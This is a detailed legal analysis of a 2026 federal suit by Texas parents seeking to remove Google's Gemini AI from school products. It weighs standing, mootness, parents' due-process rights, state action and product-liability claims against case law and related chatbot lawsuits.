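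The parents can also argue that Google itself has sometimes turned on features. The Berkeley parent described teachers trying to keep up with newly activated features. If records confirm that account, Google would be the direct cause of a child's exposure to those features. This argument will be weaker after the November policy takes effect, because an administrator will have to turn on each product.

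The parents' other argument is that an administrator who must accept AI to keep Search has no real choice. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that led a second agency to hold back their water. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because the first agency's opinion had a "determinative or coercive effect" on what the second did. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge California emissions rules that applied to carmakers, because the rules would predictably lead the carmakers to build fewer petrol cars.

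Schools' responses to Google are harder to predict. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports growing pushback from district leaders, and Los Angeles has already disabled the AI summaries on school devices. Each district that refuses Google's terms weakens the claim that Google controls the decision. The parents would have a stronger argument with evidence from their own children's districts, such as an email in which an administrator says the district accepted the AI only to keep Search.

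The coercion argument also covers only part of the suit. If a school can refuse the Gemini app and keep Search, as Google's announcement suggests, the condition on Search can't explain why the school turned on the app. For the app and for Gemini in Classroom, the parents have to rely on Google's role as the supplier.

### Whether an order would help

A judge will also ask whether an order would relieve the injury, and for some orders that depends on the school. If Google had to remove Gemini from its education products, pupils would lose access through them whatever their school wanted. A parental consent rule would also work directly, because each family could refuse. Faisal reports that the parents' fallback requests also include an off switch for the AI features in Search. That would help a child only if the school used it, so a family whose district wants to keep the AI may lack standing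 to request the switch.

The parents are complaining about what happens on school accounts, and an order needs to relieve only the injury in the case. Google could object that children would turn to ChatGPT or use Gemini on their own phones, but that should not defeat standing.

Google's statement that it cannot separate AI from Search is a better objection, but only to an order requiring Search without AI. The Los Angeles example weakens it. A union of Google workers has also petitioned executives to let schools disable the AI and keep Search, which weakens the objection too, though less, since the workers presumably think it can be done. If Google had to withdraw Search from schools altogether, pupils would no longer see its AI summaries there, though many parents would dislike that result.

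### Three invented pupils

Suppose Maya's district blocked all of Google's AI tools before 1 December, when the parents sued. CBS News lists Chicago's public schools among the districts that block generative AI. Maya may have been harmed in the past, but under *Lyons* she can get an order only if she shows that the harm is likely to return. She could do that if Google's new features keep getting past the block. A block due to expire also helps her a little. The moratoriums in Los Angeles and New York City last only a year, but nobody knows what either district will do afterwards, and *Clapper* discourages judges from guessing.

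Owen's district has the tools turned on, so he sees AI Overviews when he searches and uses Gemini in Classroom for his assignments. His parents say his writing has become worse since he started. He has a continuing injury from Google's software, and an order removing Gemini would end his use of it at school. Google can dispute whether Gemini made his writing worse, but that is mainly a question for later in the case. If one of the 11 children is in Owen's position, the parents should be able to establish standing for most of what they are asking for.

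Priya's school keeps its current settings until the November policy takes effect. If AI Overviews appear in her searches, she is in much the same position as Owen, and judges assess standing as of the day the plaintiffs sued. Her standing to challenge the new policy is harder to show, because her district has not yet decided whether to turn Gemini on under it.

Google can argue that this part of the case is unripe, meaning that it depends on events that may never happen. To decide whether a claim is ripe, a judge considers whether the court has enough facts to rule now and how much waiting would hurt the plaintiffs. Google has not yet settled the details of the policy. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, notes that schools will soon have to decide, but that burden falls on the schools, not on Priya's parents. A judge could reasonably put off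 this part of the case while letting claims about the current products proceed. The delay would probably be short, because the parents could ask to update their complaint once the policy took effect.

### If Google changes its products during the case

Even if the parents have standing now, the case can become moot, meaning an order would no longer make a difference to them. Google could argue that this happens when the new defaults arrive, at least for children whose schools leave everything turned off.

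Judges are suspicious of this argument when the defendant changed its conduct voluntarily, because it could change back once the case ended. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company accused of putting too much mercury into a South Carolina river began obeying its permit and later closed the plant. The Supreme Court said this would make the case moot only if the company showed it was "absolutely clear" that the pollution could not reasonably be expected to start again. Google announced its policy four weeks before the parents sued, so the policy looks less like an attempt to escape this case. But the blog post announcing it doesn't bind Google, which can change a default setting much more easily than Laidlaw could reopen a plant.

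A stronger promise could be enough. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike had accused a smaller company of copying a shoe, then promised unconditionally and irrevocably not to sue over that company's existing shoes or similar ones. The Supreme Court held that the dispute was over. Google might end this case the same way by committing permanently, in its contracts with schools or in a settlement with the FTC, to keep Gemini off and let schools have Search without it. That would give the parents much of what they asked for in the alternative. They could still argue that the dispute isn't over because they also want a say when a school chooses to turn the AI on.

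The policy Google has announced would not go that far. In a 1993 case from Jacksonville, Florida, contractors challenged a city programme that set aside some public contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. The city repealed it and adopted a similar one, and the Supreme Court let the case continue because the new programme disadvantaged the contractors in the same basic way. The parents can argue that making Search conditional on AI continues the problem they sued over. The argument works better for a child whose school accepts the condition than for one whose school refuses it.

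A change by the school is a greater threat to the parents' case. The rule about voluntary changes applies to defendants, and school districts aren't defendants. If Owen's district bans generative AI for its own reasons, his claim could become moot even though Google has promised nothing. The same could happen if he graduates or moves to another school. If the judge certifies a class before then, the case can usually continue for the remaining members, so the parents have a reason to seek certification early.

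The parents could also request nominal damages, typically one dollar. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a Georgia college had stopped a student from speaking about his religion on campus and dropped its restrictions after he sued. The Supreme Court held that the case could continue because he had requested nominal damages for a violation that had already happened. The same request could allow the parents' constitutional claim to continue even if Google changed its products, but it would not give them standing to seek an order.

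## The constitutional claim about parents' rights

Of the counts reported so far, only the Section 1983 count accuses Google of violating the US Constitution. Faisal describes it as a claim based on parents' due process rights. Section 1983 is a federal statute from 1871 that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. The statute itself creates no rights, so the parents must base their claim on a right in the Constitution.

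This count best matches Meetali Jain's description of the suit as fundamentally a civil rights case. In Tech Justice Law's announcement, Jain accuses Google of forcing AI into classrooms and says that parents deserve a say in their child's "upbringing, education, and safety". Supreme Court cases on parents' rights repeatedly use the words "upbringing" and "education". Jain also says that children deserve a society that values their "mental autonomy", but that is harder to fit into a count about parents' rights.

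The parents' lawyers also have practical reasons to include the count. It lets a federal court hear the case, and plaintiffs who win under Section 1983 can usually make the defendant pay their legal fees. The Supreme Court limited these fee awards in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended licences over unpaid court fines, and the state then repealed the law. The Court held that the drivers could not recover fees because they had not won a final judgment. The parents' lawyers could face the same problem if the parents won a preliminary injunction and Google then changed its products.

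To succeed on this claim, the parents must show that they lost a right the Constitution protects and that Google's part in that loss counts as state action, meaning conduct the law treats as the government's. The claim can help only families with children in public schools, because a private school's choice of software is not a government decision.

### The right to direct a child's upbringing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Courts have read those words as giving two kinds of protection. Procedural due process requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away their life, liberty or property. Substantive due process protects a few fundamental liberties that the government can restrict only for a very strong reason, however fair its procedures. Parents' rights fall mainly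 under substantive due process.

The Supreme Court first recognised these rights in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). Robert Meyer taught a ten-year-old to read German at a Lutheran school, and Nebraska convicted him under a law against teaching young children in foreign languages. The Court overturned the conviction, partly because parents were entitled to hire him to teach their children. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, a Catholic order and a military academy challenged an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. The Court struck it down, holding that it interfered with parents' freedom to direct their children's upbringing and education.

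In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a mother in Washington state wanted to limit how often her daughters visited their late father's parents. State law let judges grant visits to anyone if they thought the visits would be best for the child. The Supreme Court sided with the mother, and four justices called parents' interest in the care and control of their children perhaps the oldest liberty the Court had recognised. But no opinion had a majority, and the Court did not settle how strong a reason a state needs to override a parent.

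None of these cases was about how a public school teaches. When parents have challenged that, they have usually lost.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Littlefield v. Forney Independent School District* (2001) would bind a judge in Marshall. Parents in a district east of Dallas had objected to compulsory school uniforms. The court accepted that parents may have a fundamental right to direct their children's education but held that the right did not cover this objection. The district therefore needed only a rational reason for its policy, and the court accepted better discipline as one. In 2010 the same court rejected a claim by parents at another Texas school, which had kept the mother out of some areas because she would not let staff scan her driving licence.

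If the case moved to California, the judge would have to follow *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005). The district had sent parents a consent letter that did not mention sex, then given children in the first, third and fifth grades a psychological survey that included questions about it. The Ninth Circuit held that parents have no fundamental right to be their children's only source of information about sex and cannot dictate what a public school teaches.

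Like the parents' case, *Brown v. Hot, Sexy and Safer Productions* (1995) involved an outside company. A Massachusetts high school had hired the company to run a sexually explicit assembly about AIDS that students had to attend. Two students and their parents sued the company and school officials. The First Circuit in Boston upheld the dismissal of the case. It reasoned that parents can choose a different school for their child, but that schools could not function if each parent had a constitutional right to a different curriculum.

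A school's choice of software looks much like its choice of textbooks. If a judge agrees, a school could easily give a rational reason for using Gemini, such as preparing pupils for jobs that involve AI. The parents' claim therefore depends largely on how the judge defines the right. Under *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), a judge must define a claimed right carefully and ask whether it is deeply rooted in American history. Google will say that the parents want a right to keep generative AI out of public school classrooms, which has no history.

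The parents' best reply is that Gemini, unlike a textbook, can hold a conversation with a child about running away from home. In the complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal, they allege that Google's AI has led children to "replace human relationships with synthetic relationships with Gemini". On this view, the parents are defending their right to decide who advises their child on personal and emotional matters, which has a much longer history than a right to choose software. The argument is strong for a chatbot that responds to a lonely teenager, but the suit also covers uses where it is weak, such as an AI Overview about photosynthesis.

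### Two recent Supreme Court rulings

In the past two years the Supreme Court has twice sided with parents against public schools. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a Maryland district had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary school reading lessons. It let parents withdraw their children from those lessons at first, but later stopped allowing it. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian parents sued. The Court held 6–3 that they were entitled to a preliminary injunction. Until the litigation ended, the district had to notify them before using the books and excuse their children.

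*Mahmoud* gives the Texas parents little direct help, although its outcome resembles one of their fallback requests, that Google obtain verifiable parental consent before Gemini can be switched on. The Court relied on the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise, and press reports describe the Texas parents' objections as educational, psychological and political. The Court built on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which it let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade but said that a philosophical objection to modern society would not have been enough. A family that objected on religious grounds to a chatbot giving its child moral advice would have a better argument, at least against the school.

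The second ruling, *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, is more useful to the parents suing over Gemini. Under California policies, schools generally did not tell parents that their child was using a different name or gender at school unless the child consented. In December 2025 a federal judge in San Diego ruled for a class of parents and teachers and blocked the policies. The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court let it take effect again for the parents while the appeal continued. The majority thought the religious parents were likely to win under *Mahmoud*. It also thought parents who relied on due process alone were likely to win, because the state could not shut parents out of decisions about their children's mental health.

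*Mirabelli* therefore helps parents who have no religious objection. The Texas parents say that Google's products may steer children towards a chatbot for psychotherapy, and that Google activated Gemini without telling parents. They can argue that this shuts them out of the kind of decision at issue in *Mirabelli*. The comparison is strongest for a child who talked to Gemini about self-harm on a school account without their parents' knowledge.

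The California policies in *Mirabelli*, however, told schools to keep particular information about a child from that child's parents. A school that gives a whole class an AI tool hasn't made any decision about one pupil's mental health, and the parents can usually find out about the tool. *Mirabelli* was also a ruling on an emergency request, in which the Court only predicted who would win. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was deciding a difficult question in a hurry. A Texas judge would have to take the ruling seriously but could limit it to cases in which officials conceal information.

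*Mirabelli* provides clearer support for a right to be told than for a right to have Gemini removed. The parents might therefore do better with a procedural claim that schools must notify them and let them object before a child uses Gemini. They would still have to show that a protected liberty was at stake, and any order they won would probably be narrower than the one they want.

### Whether Google's conduct counts as the state's

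Even a clear violation of parents' rights would not be enough to win this count, because the Constitution mostly restrains governments. *Is Google a State Agent?* (Gray, 2024) quotes Justice Samuel Alito lamenting that some of the greatest threats to privacy may come from powerful companies, to which the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches do not apply. Due process requirements do not apply to such companies either.

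A private company can be a state actor in a few situations. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), an oil supplier said that a Virginia truck stop operator owed it money. The supplier had a court clerk issue an order freezing some of his property, and a sheriff carried it out. The Supreme Court set a two-part test. First, the harm must come from a right or rule that the state created, or from someone for whom the state is responsible. Second, it must be fair to call the defendant a state actor. The supplier met both parts because it used a state procedure and acted together with state officials to seize the property.

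The Court decided two other cases on the same day and ruled against the plaintiffs in both. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, New York nursing homes had decided to move patients to places that offered less care. The state paid most of the patients' bills and regulated the homes closely, but the Court found no state action because doctors and administrators had made the decisions using their own medical judgement. It said that a state is responsible for a private decision only if the state coerced or very strongly encouraged it.

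*Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* is worse for the parents because it involved education. A private school in Massachusetts taught troubled teenagers whom public school districts had sent there, and public money made up at least 90% of its budget in most years. Several employees said the school had fired them for speaking out. The Court held that the school was not a state actor. It compared the school to a company that builds roads or warships for the government. Such a company's actions don't become the government's, even if all its work comes from public contracts. If a school funded almost entirely by public money was not a state actor, a software supplier with many other customers is even less likely to be one.

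In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run public-access television channels. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and the Court held by five votes to four that this was not state action. It listed three situations in which a private body can be a state actor:

- it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed
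- the government compels it to act
- it acts jointly with the government

The parents can't easily use the first of these, since private schools have always existed in the United States, and *Pierce*, one of the parents' main precedents, protected such schools. The second doesn't fit either, because nobody says that a state forced Google to put Gemini into its education products, so the parents are left with joint action.

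The parents' best precedent for treating Google as a partner of the schools may be *West v. Atkins* (1988). The Supreme Court held that a private doctor working part-time under contract at a North Carolina prison hospital was a state actor when he treated prisoners. The state had a constitutional duty to provide medical care, it had handed that duty to him, and the prisoners could not go to anyone else. The parents could say that pupils are in a similar position, because the law requires them to attend school and the school decides which software they use. But the US Constitution does not require a state to provide education, and pupils go home each afternoon. Google also sells a product, whereas the doctor personally carried out the prison's responsibility for each patient.

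### The problem with the coercion argument

The parents accuse Google of using its dominance to coerce schools into accepting AI. That accusation helps them show that Google caused their injuries, but it weakens this count. In most coercion cases, the plaintiff argues that a private company's decision was really the government's because the government pressured the company. The parents allege the reverse, that a private company pressured the government. By the same logic, the more Google coerced a school, the more the school's decision looks like Google's rather than the government's.

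For the constitutional claim to succeed, the parents need evidence that Google and the school acted together. If a school freely chose to use Gemini, the state made the decision and Google was only a supplier, like the contractor in *Rendell-Baker*. If Google decided and the school had no say, a private company acted alone.

Much of the evidence so far suggests that either Google or a school district acted alone. Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google switched on Gemini by default for many K-12 accounts in August 2026 and left administrators to notice the change themselves. If a school didn't know about the default, the decision was Google's. Los Angeles Unified, by contrast, disabled AI Mode and AI Overviews on its own. The complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal, also accuses Google of "abusing the trust of school districts", which makes the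 districts sound more like victims than partners.

One of the parents' two possible answers relies on *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), in which leaseholders alleged that a company and others had bribed a Texas state judge to issue an order stopping oil production on their leases. The judge was immune from a damages claim, but the Supreme Court held that the leaseholders could sue the people accused of paying the bribe, because they had allegedly joined corruptly with a state official in using his power. Under *Dennis*, a private party can be a state actor even if it started the scheme and the official is no longer a defendant. This would help the parents avoid an objection that they should have sued the schools too. But the comparison may fail because a school that gives in to Google to keep Search may not have agreed to a common plan, as a bribed judge has.

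The other answer relies on *Lugar*. The clerk and the sheriff in that case did what the oil supplier asked, and nobody had to show that they shared its aims. The parents could argue that a school likewise lends Google its power over pupils by requiring them to use a Chromebook with Gemini on it. However, the Supreme Court said its decision covered only that kind of property seizure, and Virginia law had given the supplier a special procedure for using the state's power. Google used no comparable procedure, but offered a product on conditions, as any company with enough market power can do.

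Google's defences may seem inconsistent too. On causation, Google is likely to say that schools control their technology, as it did in a statement that ABC News carried. On state action, it will say that its product decisions are private. Pointing out the tension won't help the parents much, because Google can reply that it decides what to sell and schools decide what to use, and that neither decision makes it part of the government.

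The November policy changes this argument only slightly. Administrators will have to turn Gemini on, which will make the state's role clearer and Google's role smaller. Google's pilot of Guided Learning in selected schools could be more useful to the parents, because a school that helps a company test a product on its pupils looks more like the company's partner. But the parents would need to show what the school agreed to do, and that one of the 11 children was affected. They are more likely to find this evidence in discovery, which they will reach on this count only if the count survives a motion to dismiss.

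A judge will probably dismiss the count for lack of state action, without deciding how far parents' rights extend. The product liability and other state-law claims would remain, as long as the court has another basis for hearing them.

### The earlier suit over pupils' data

Another group of parents has already brought constitutional claims against Google over school software in *Schwarz v. Google*, the proposed student data class action before Judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco. They sued on 7 April 2025, according to Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025). Isaiah Poritz reports that they accuse Google of secretly gathering "thousands of data points that span a child's life". They say this violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Fourteenth. They also bring claims under wiretap and California privacy laws.

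Gemini was already part of that dispute. Government Technology lists it, along with Gmail and Chat, among the products through which Google can collect children's names, locations and browsing. The suit alleges that Google uses the data to create, improve and market products it sells to schools. Google called the allegations false. It said it never uses information from its core education services for targeted advertising and requires schools to get parents' consent "when needed".

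To show state action without relying on coercion, the *Schwarz* families can argue that schools require pupils to use the software and that Google collects data under the schools' authority. This avoids much of the tension in the Texas case. The argument is still difficult after *Rendell-Baker*, where working for the government under contract was not enough to establish state action.

Google asked Seeborg to dismiss the case in July 2025. It relied on the schools' consent and also argued that the federal law on children's online privacy overrode the families' state-law claims (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data*, 2025). The second argument does not affect constitutional claims. The families replied in August that Google was misreading laws meant to protect children. In the brief that MLex quotes, they told Seeborg that a law giving children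 more privacy cannot let a company take children's data because a school agreed.

Google's reliance on schools' consent could help the families show state action. If Google says it may collect a child's data because a public school agreed on the parents' behalf, it is relying on the school's official power over that child. The families can argue that this meets the first part of the *Lugar* test, which asks whether the harm comes from a right the state created. They would still have to show under the second part that Google was a state actor, and a company doesn't usually become one by relying on a customer's permission.

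MLex reported that Seeborg would consider the motion in the week of 20 October 2025. Press coverage does not make clear whether the constitutional claims survived. If they did, the ruling would give the Texas parents a useful precedent on state action, though it would not bind a judge in Marshall. It would do less to help them establish the parental right itself, because a school that secretly lets a company search a pupil's data raises different questions from one that gives the pupil an AI tool.

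*Chicago Schools, Tech Firm Can't Shake Student Privacy Suit* (Grande, 2025) reports on a similar Illinois case over the monitoring of students' communications. A federal judge dismissed a constitutional claim but let federal wiretap claims and others proceed, keeping both the Chicago Board of Education and a technology company as defendants. The Texas parents' suit could likewise lose its constitutional claim early while its more ordinary claims continue.

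### Suing the school district instead

Parents can avoid most of the state action problem by suing a school district, which is part of the government. Parents sued one on 26 August 2026 in *Lev v. Lower Merion School District*, in the federal court in Philadelphia. According to Education Week (2026), they claim a broad Fourteenth Amendment right to oversee their children's upbringing and education, and the case appears to be one of the first broad legal challenges to school technology programmes. The EdTech Law Center, which also represents the parents suing Google in Texas, is backing the Lower Merion parents.

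*Lev* is probably a better test of whether parents can refuse classroom technology, because the judge is less likely to dismiss the case before reaching that question. The families still have to overcome the many rulings that leave teaching to schools. Even if they win, an order against Lower Merion would cover only one district in Pennsylvania, while the Texas parents want to change what Google supplies to schools across the country.

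## The product liability and negligence claims

If the judge dismisses the Section 1983 count, the parents will depend mainly on state law. Their main state-law claims are design defect, failure to warn and negligence, which injured people have long brought against manufacturers. These claims don't require state action, so Google's status as a private company is no defence. But they exist to compensate people for injuries, and the parents aren't asking for compensation.

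The parents allege that Gemini is defective partly because it is hard to avoid. Stanciuc reports that they describe a dedicated key on Chromebook keyboards, a button in the system tray (the row of icons in the corner of the screen), and access to the chatbot inside Gmail, Docs and Classroom. They say administrators struggle to find all the switches that control it. They also allege that Gemini makes cheating effortless, doesn't make clear to children that it is a machine, and lacks safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

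The parents allege that Google gave families and administrators no warning when it switched Gemini on for pupils in August, according to Focal News' *Berkeley Parent Joins Federal Lawsuit Seeking to Remove Google's Gemini AI* (2026). The Berkeley parent said the school district had assured families that pupils could not open the Gemini website, but had not explained that they would still get AI-written answers in Google Search. This account could also help Google, because the district would share the blame for leaving families uninformed if it knew about those answers and didn't mention them.

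The negligence count depends on a duty of care, which Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* explains as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from a company's products. To show that Google could foresee harm, the parents cite DeepMind's research on "intellectual deskilling" and Sundar Pichai's memo to staff. The research is better evidence because deskilling is one of the harms they allege. The memo concerned the launch of Google's first chatbot, which was not a school product.

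### What the parents must prove

The details vary by state. In Texas, the elements are roughly these:

| Count | What the plaintiff must prove | What the court examines |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous, a safer alternative design existed, and the defect caused the injury | The product |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have foreseen a risk and did not warn of it adequately, which made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | The warnings and instructions |
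| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, which caused the injury | The defendant's conduct |

A design defect claim is usually a form of strict liability, so a company can lose even if it was careful. Lawyers often use the same facts to plead negligence as well. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, list design defect and failure to warn twice in their *First Amended Complaint*, once under strict liability and once under negligence. In Texas, plaintiffs who plead negligent design must still show that there was a safer alternative design, because the state's Supreme Court requires one for that claim too.

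Texas courts decide whether a design is unreasonably dangerous by weighing its risks against its usefulness. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer substitute exists, and whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or much more expensive. They also consider what users know about the danger and what ordinary consumers expect.

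Google could not defeat the design claim just by adding a notice that AI makes mistakes. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a warning label and tried to fit a tyre to a wheel of the wrong size, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld his design defect claim because the company could have used a safer design.

A manufacturer need not warn people about dangers that everyone knows. In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), the same court held that the general health risks of smoking were common knowledge when a Texas man took it up in 1952, but it did not find that the risk of addiction was also common knowledge. Google could similarly argue that everyone knows pupils can cheat with a chatbot. It would have more trouble arguing that parents knew a child might come to depend on one emotionally, especially if they didn't know the chatbot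 was there.

Google will probably also argue that its duty was to warn schools, which could then tell families. Texas law sometimes allows this defense. In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), a bottle cap flew off and hit a man in the eye. The Texas Supreme Court held that the company that designed the capping process could meet its duty by adequately warning the bottler. Google's guide for administrators explained where to find some of the switches, but those instructions did not warn about what the software might do to a child.

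### Is software a product?

Strict liability covers products but not services or information. Chromebooks and the Gemini key on their keyboards are physical products, but most of the alleged harm comes from software that Google supplies over the internet and text that its AI generates.

Courts have refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it suggested that software might be a product when it fails to work as designed. In *Way v. Boy Scouts of America* (1993), a mother sued over a magazine supplement on shooting sports after her 12-year-old son died in a gun accident. A Texas appeals court held that the words and information in the supplement were not a product.

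An AI Overview resembles an encyclopedia entry, so Google can cite both cases to argue that its answers are not products. The cases are less useful against a complaint that the software has no off switch.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot app. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

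Google was a defendant even though it did not run Character.AI. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google to start the company and later returned to Google. National Law Review's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance*, which covers the similar Texas suit, says the deal that brought them back was reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because she alleged that it had helped integrate its AI models into the app. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

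The Texas parents would have less trouble than Garcia linking Google to the product, because Google supplies both Gemini and the education products that contain it. The component argument could still help them against DeepMind, which does not supply schools. However, *Garcia* does not bind the court in Marshall, because it is a trial judge's ruling from another state.

#### The social media cases

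Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the same question for social media in 2023. She oversees the federal lawsuits in which families and school districts say that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat made their platforms addictive to children. The companies argued that their platforms were not products, and the plaintiffs argued that each platform as a whole was a product. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions and asked whether each individual feature was more like a physical object or an idea. She compared parental controls to the child-resistant locks on medicine bottles and let claims about inadequate controls proceed as product claims.

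Her approach fits the parents' complaint about missing switches, because switches are also controls. It helps less with the claim that Gemini encouraged children to run away from home, because that harm came from what the chatbot told them. Missing safeguards against self-harm are harder to classify. A system that detects a child in danger and alerts an adult is a feature of the software, but a rule about what the chatbot may say in reply looks more like control over its content.

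A California state court took a different approach in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The court declined to extend product liability to the platforms, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes, but in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her a total of $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a consumer protection law.

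The *K.G.M.* verdict helps the parents because Google owns YouTube, and the jury found the company negligent in designing software that children used. The parents plead negligence separately because that claim could survive even if a judge decides that Gemini is not a product. But a jury verdict sets no precedent, and K.G.M. sued as an individual with medical evidence of her own injuries, not on behalf of a class.

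#### Chatbot cases in 2026

Plaintiffs are now using the same claims against general-purpose chatbots. In February a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal wrongful death suit in favour of a related state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both rulings were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

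In three Florida suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Google could easily make the same argument about Gemini not being a product. The argument about warnings fits Google's case less well, because the Texas parents are complaining about risks to the users themselves, not about a crime that one user committed against others.

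A judge in Marshall has no binding ruling on chatbots to follow and could reasonably rule for either side. The parents' best chance is to base the product claims on defaults, switches and alerts rather than on particular answers from Gemini.

### A switch for AI answers in Search

One of the parents' fallback requests, an off switch for the AI features in Search, is a good test of the design claim. The switch would let an administrator turn off AI Overviews and AI Mode and still give pupils the ordinary links.

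Section 82.005 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code puts the burden of proving a safer alternative design on the plaintiff. The design must, in reasonable probability, meet three conditions:

- it would have prevented or significantly reduced the risk of the plaintiff's injury
- it would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness
- it was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control

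Los Angeles Unified has disabled both AI Overviews and AI Mode on pupils' devices while keeping Search. This supports the claim that separating AI from Search is feasible, which Google disputes by saying the two are too deeply integrated. Google controls the software, so it can presumably do what a school district can. Google could reply that the district's method is unreliable or breaks other parts of Search, and the parents would need technical evidence to rebut that.

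Google's own products provide better evidence. Search worked without AI Overviews for most Americans until May 2024. That month Google also added a "Web" filter that shows only links. In its guide for administrators, Google said that AI Overviews were available to under-18s in some countries, which implies that it can already decide by age and location who sees them. The proposed switch would leave on the AI that interprets queries and ranks results, which may be impossible to remove. The parents wouldn't have to build the switch. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court said that a plaintiff need only show that the alternative design could have been developed.

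The switch would also preserve most of the product's usefulness, because schools that wanted AI answers could keep them. The parents' main demand, removing Gemini altogether, is harder to defend under this test. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), a worker was severely injured on a loader whose owner had removed its protective frame. The manufacturer had made the frame removable so that the loader could work in low spaces. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim that the frame should have been permanent, saying that a motorcycle with two extra wheels and a cab would be safer but would no longer be a motorcycle.

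Google can make the same argument about a Gemini app without Gemini. The parents answer that the product is the Chromebook or Search, both of which still work without the chatbot. This is convincing for Search, but not for the separate Gemini app, because removing the chatbot would leave nothing.

The hardest requirement for the parents to meet is that the switch reduce the risk of the child's injury. A switch helps only a child whose school uses it, which is also a problem for standing. The parents would also have to show that AI answers in Search injured one of the 11 children. That will be easier to show for AI Mode, which can hold long conversations, than for a short summary above the links.

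The parents could propose a safer AI model instead of a switch. They cite KORA, a child-safety benchmark on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73%, according to Stanciuc. The Claude score is better evidence of what Google could have done, because Anthropic released that model about two months before Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much later. Google could object that the benchmark did not test Gemini with the settings and filters that pupils get.

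#### Does the Texas statute apply?

Section 82.005 applies to a "products liability action", which the Texas code defines as a suit to recover damages for injury, death or property damage. The parents are not seeking damages, so on a literal reading the statute does not cover their suit.

Setting the statute aside would probably do little to help the parents. Texas judges required a safer alternative design before the statute existed, and *Shears* was one such case, so a judge would probably apply much the same rule without it. To make the argument, the parents would also have to stress that theirs is not an ordinary product liability case, and Google could then ask why they should be able to use product liability law at all.

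### Injury without damages

All of these counts require an injury that has already happened. A careless company is not liable for negligence if its product has hurt nobody. The parents must still prove that Gemini has injured a child, even though they have given up damages and do not have to put a dollar value on the injury. Because they want an injunction, they must also prove that the injury will continue or recur.

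Texas courts are reluctant to let people sue over a risk alone. In *Temple-Inland Forest Products v. Carter* (1999), two electricians had breathed in asbestos at work but had not developed any disease. The Texas Supreme Court held that they could not recover damages for their fear of becoming ill. The parents could answer that the Court was worried about guessing how much to pay people who might never fall ill, and that an order to prevent harm doesn't require that guess. That argument is reasonable, but a federal judge would have to extend Texas law to accept it.

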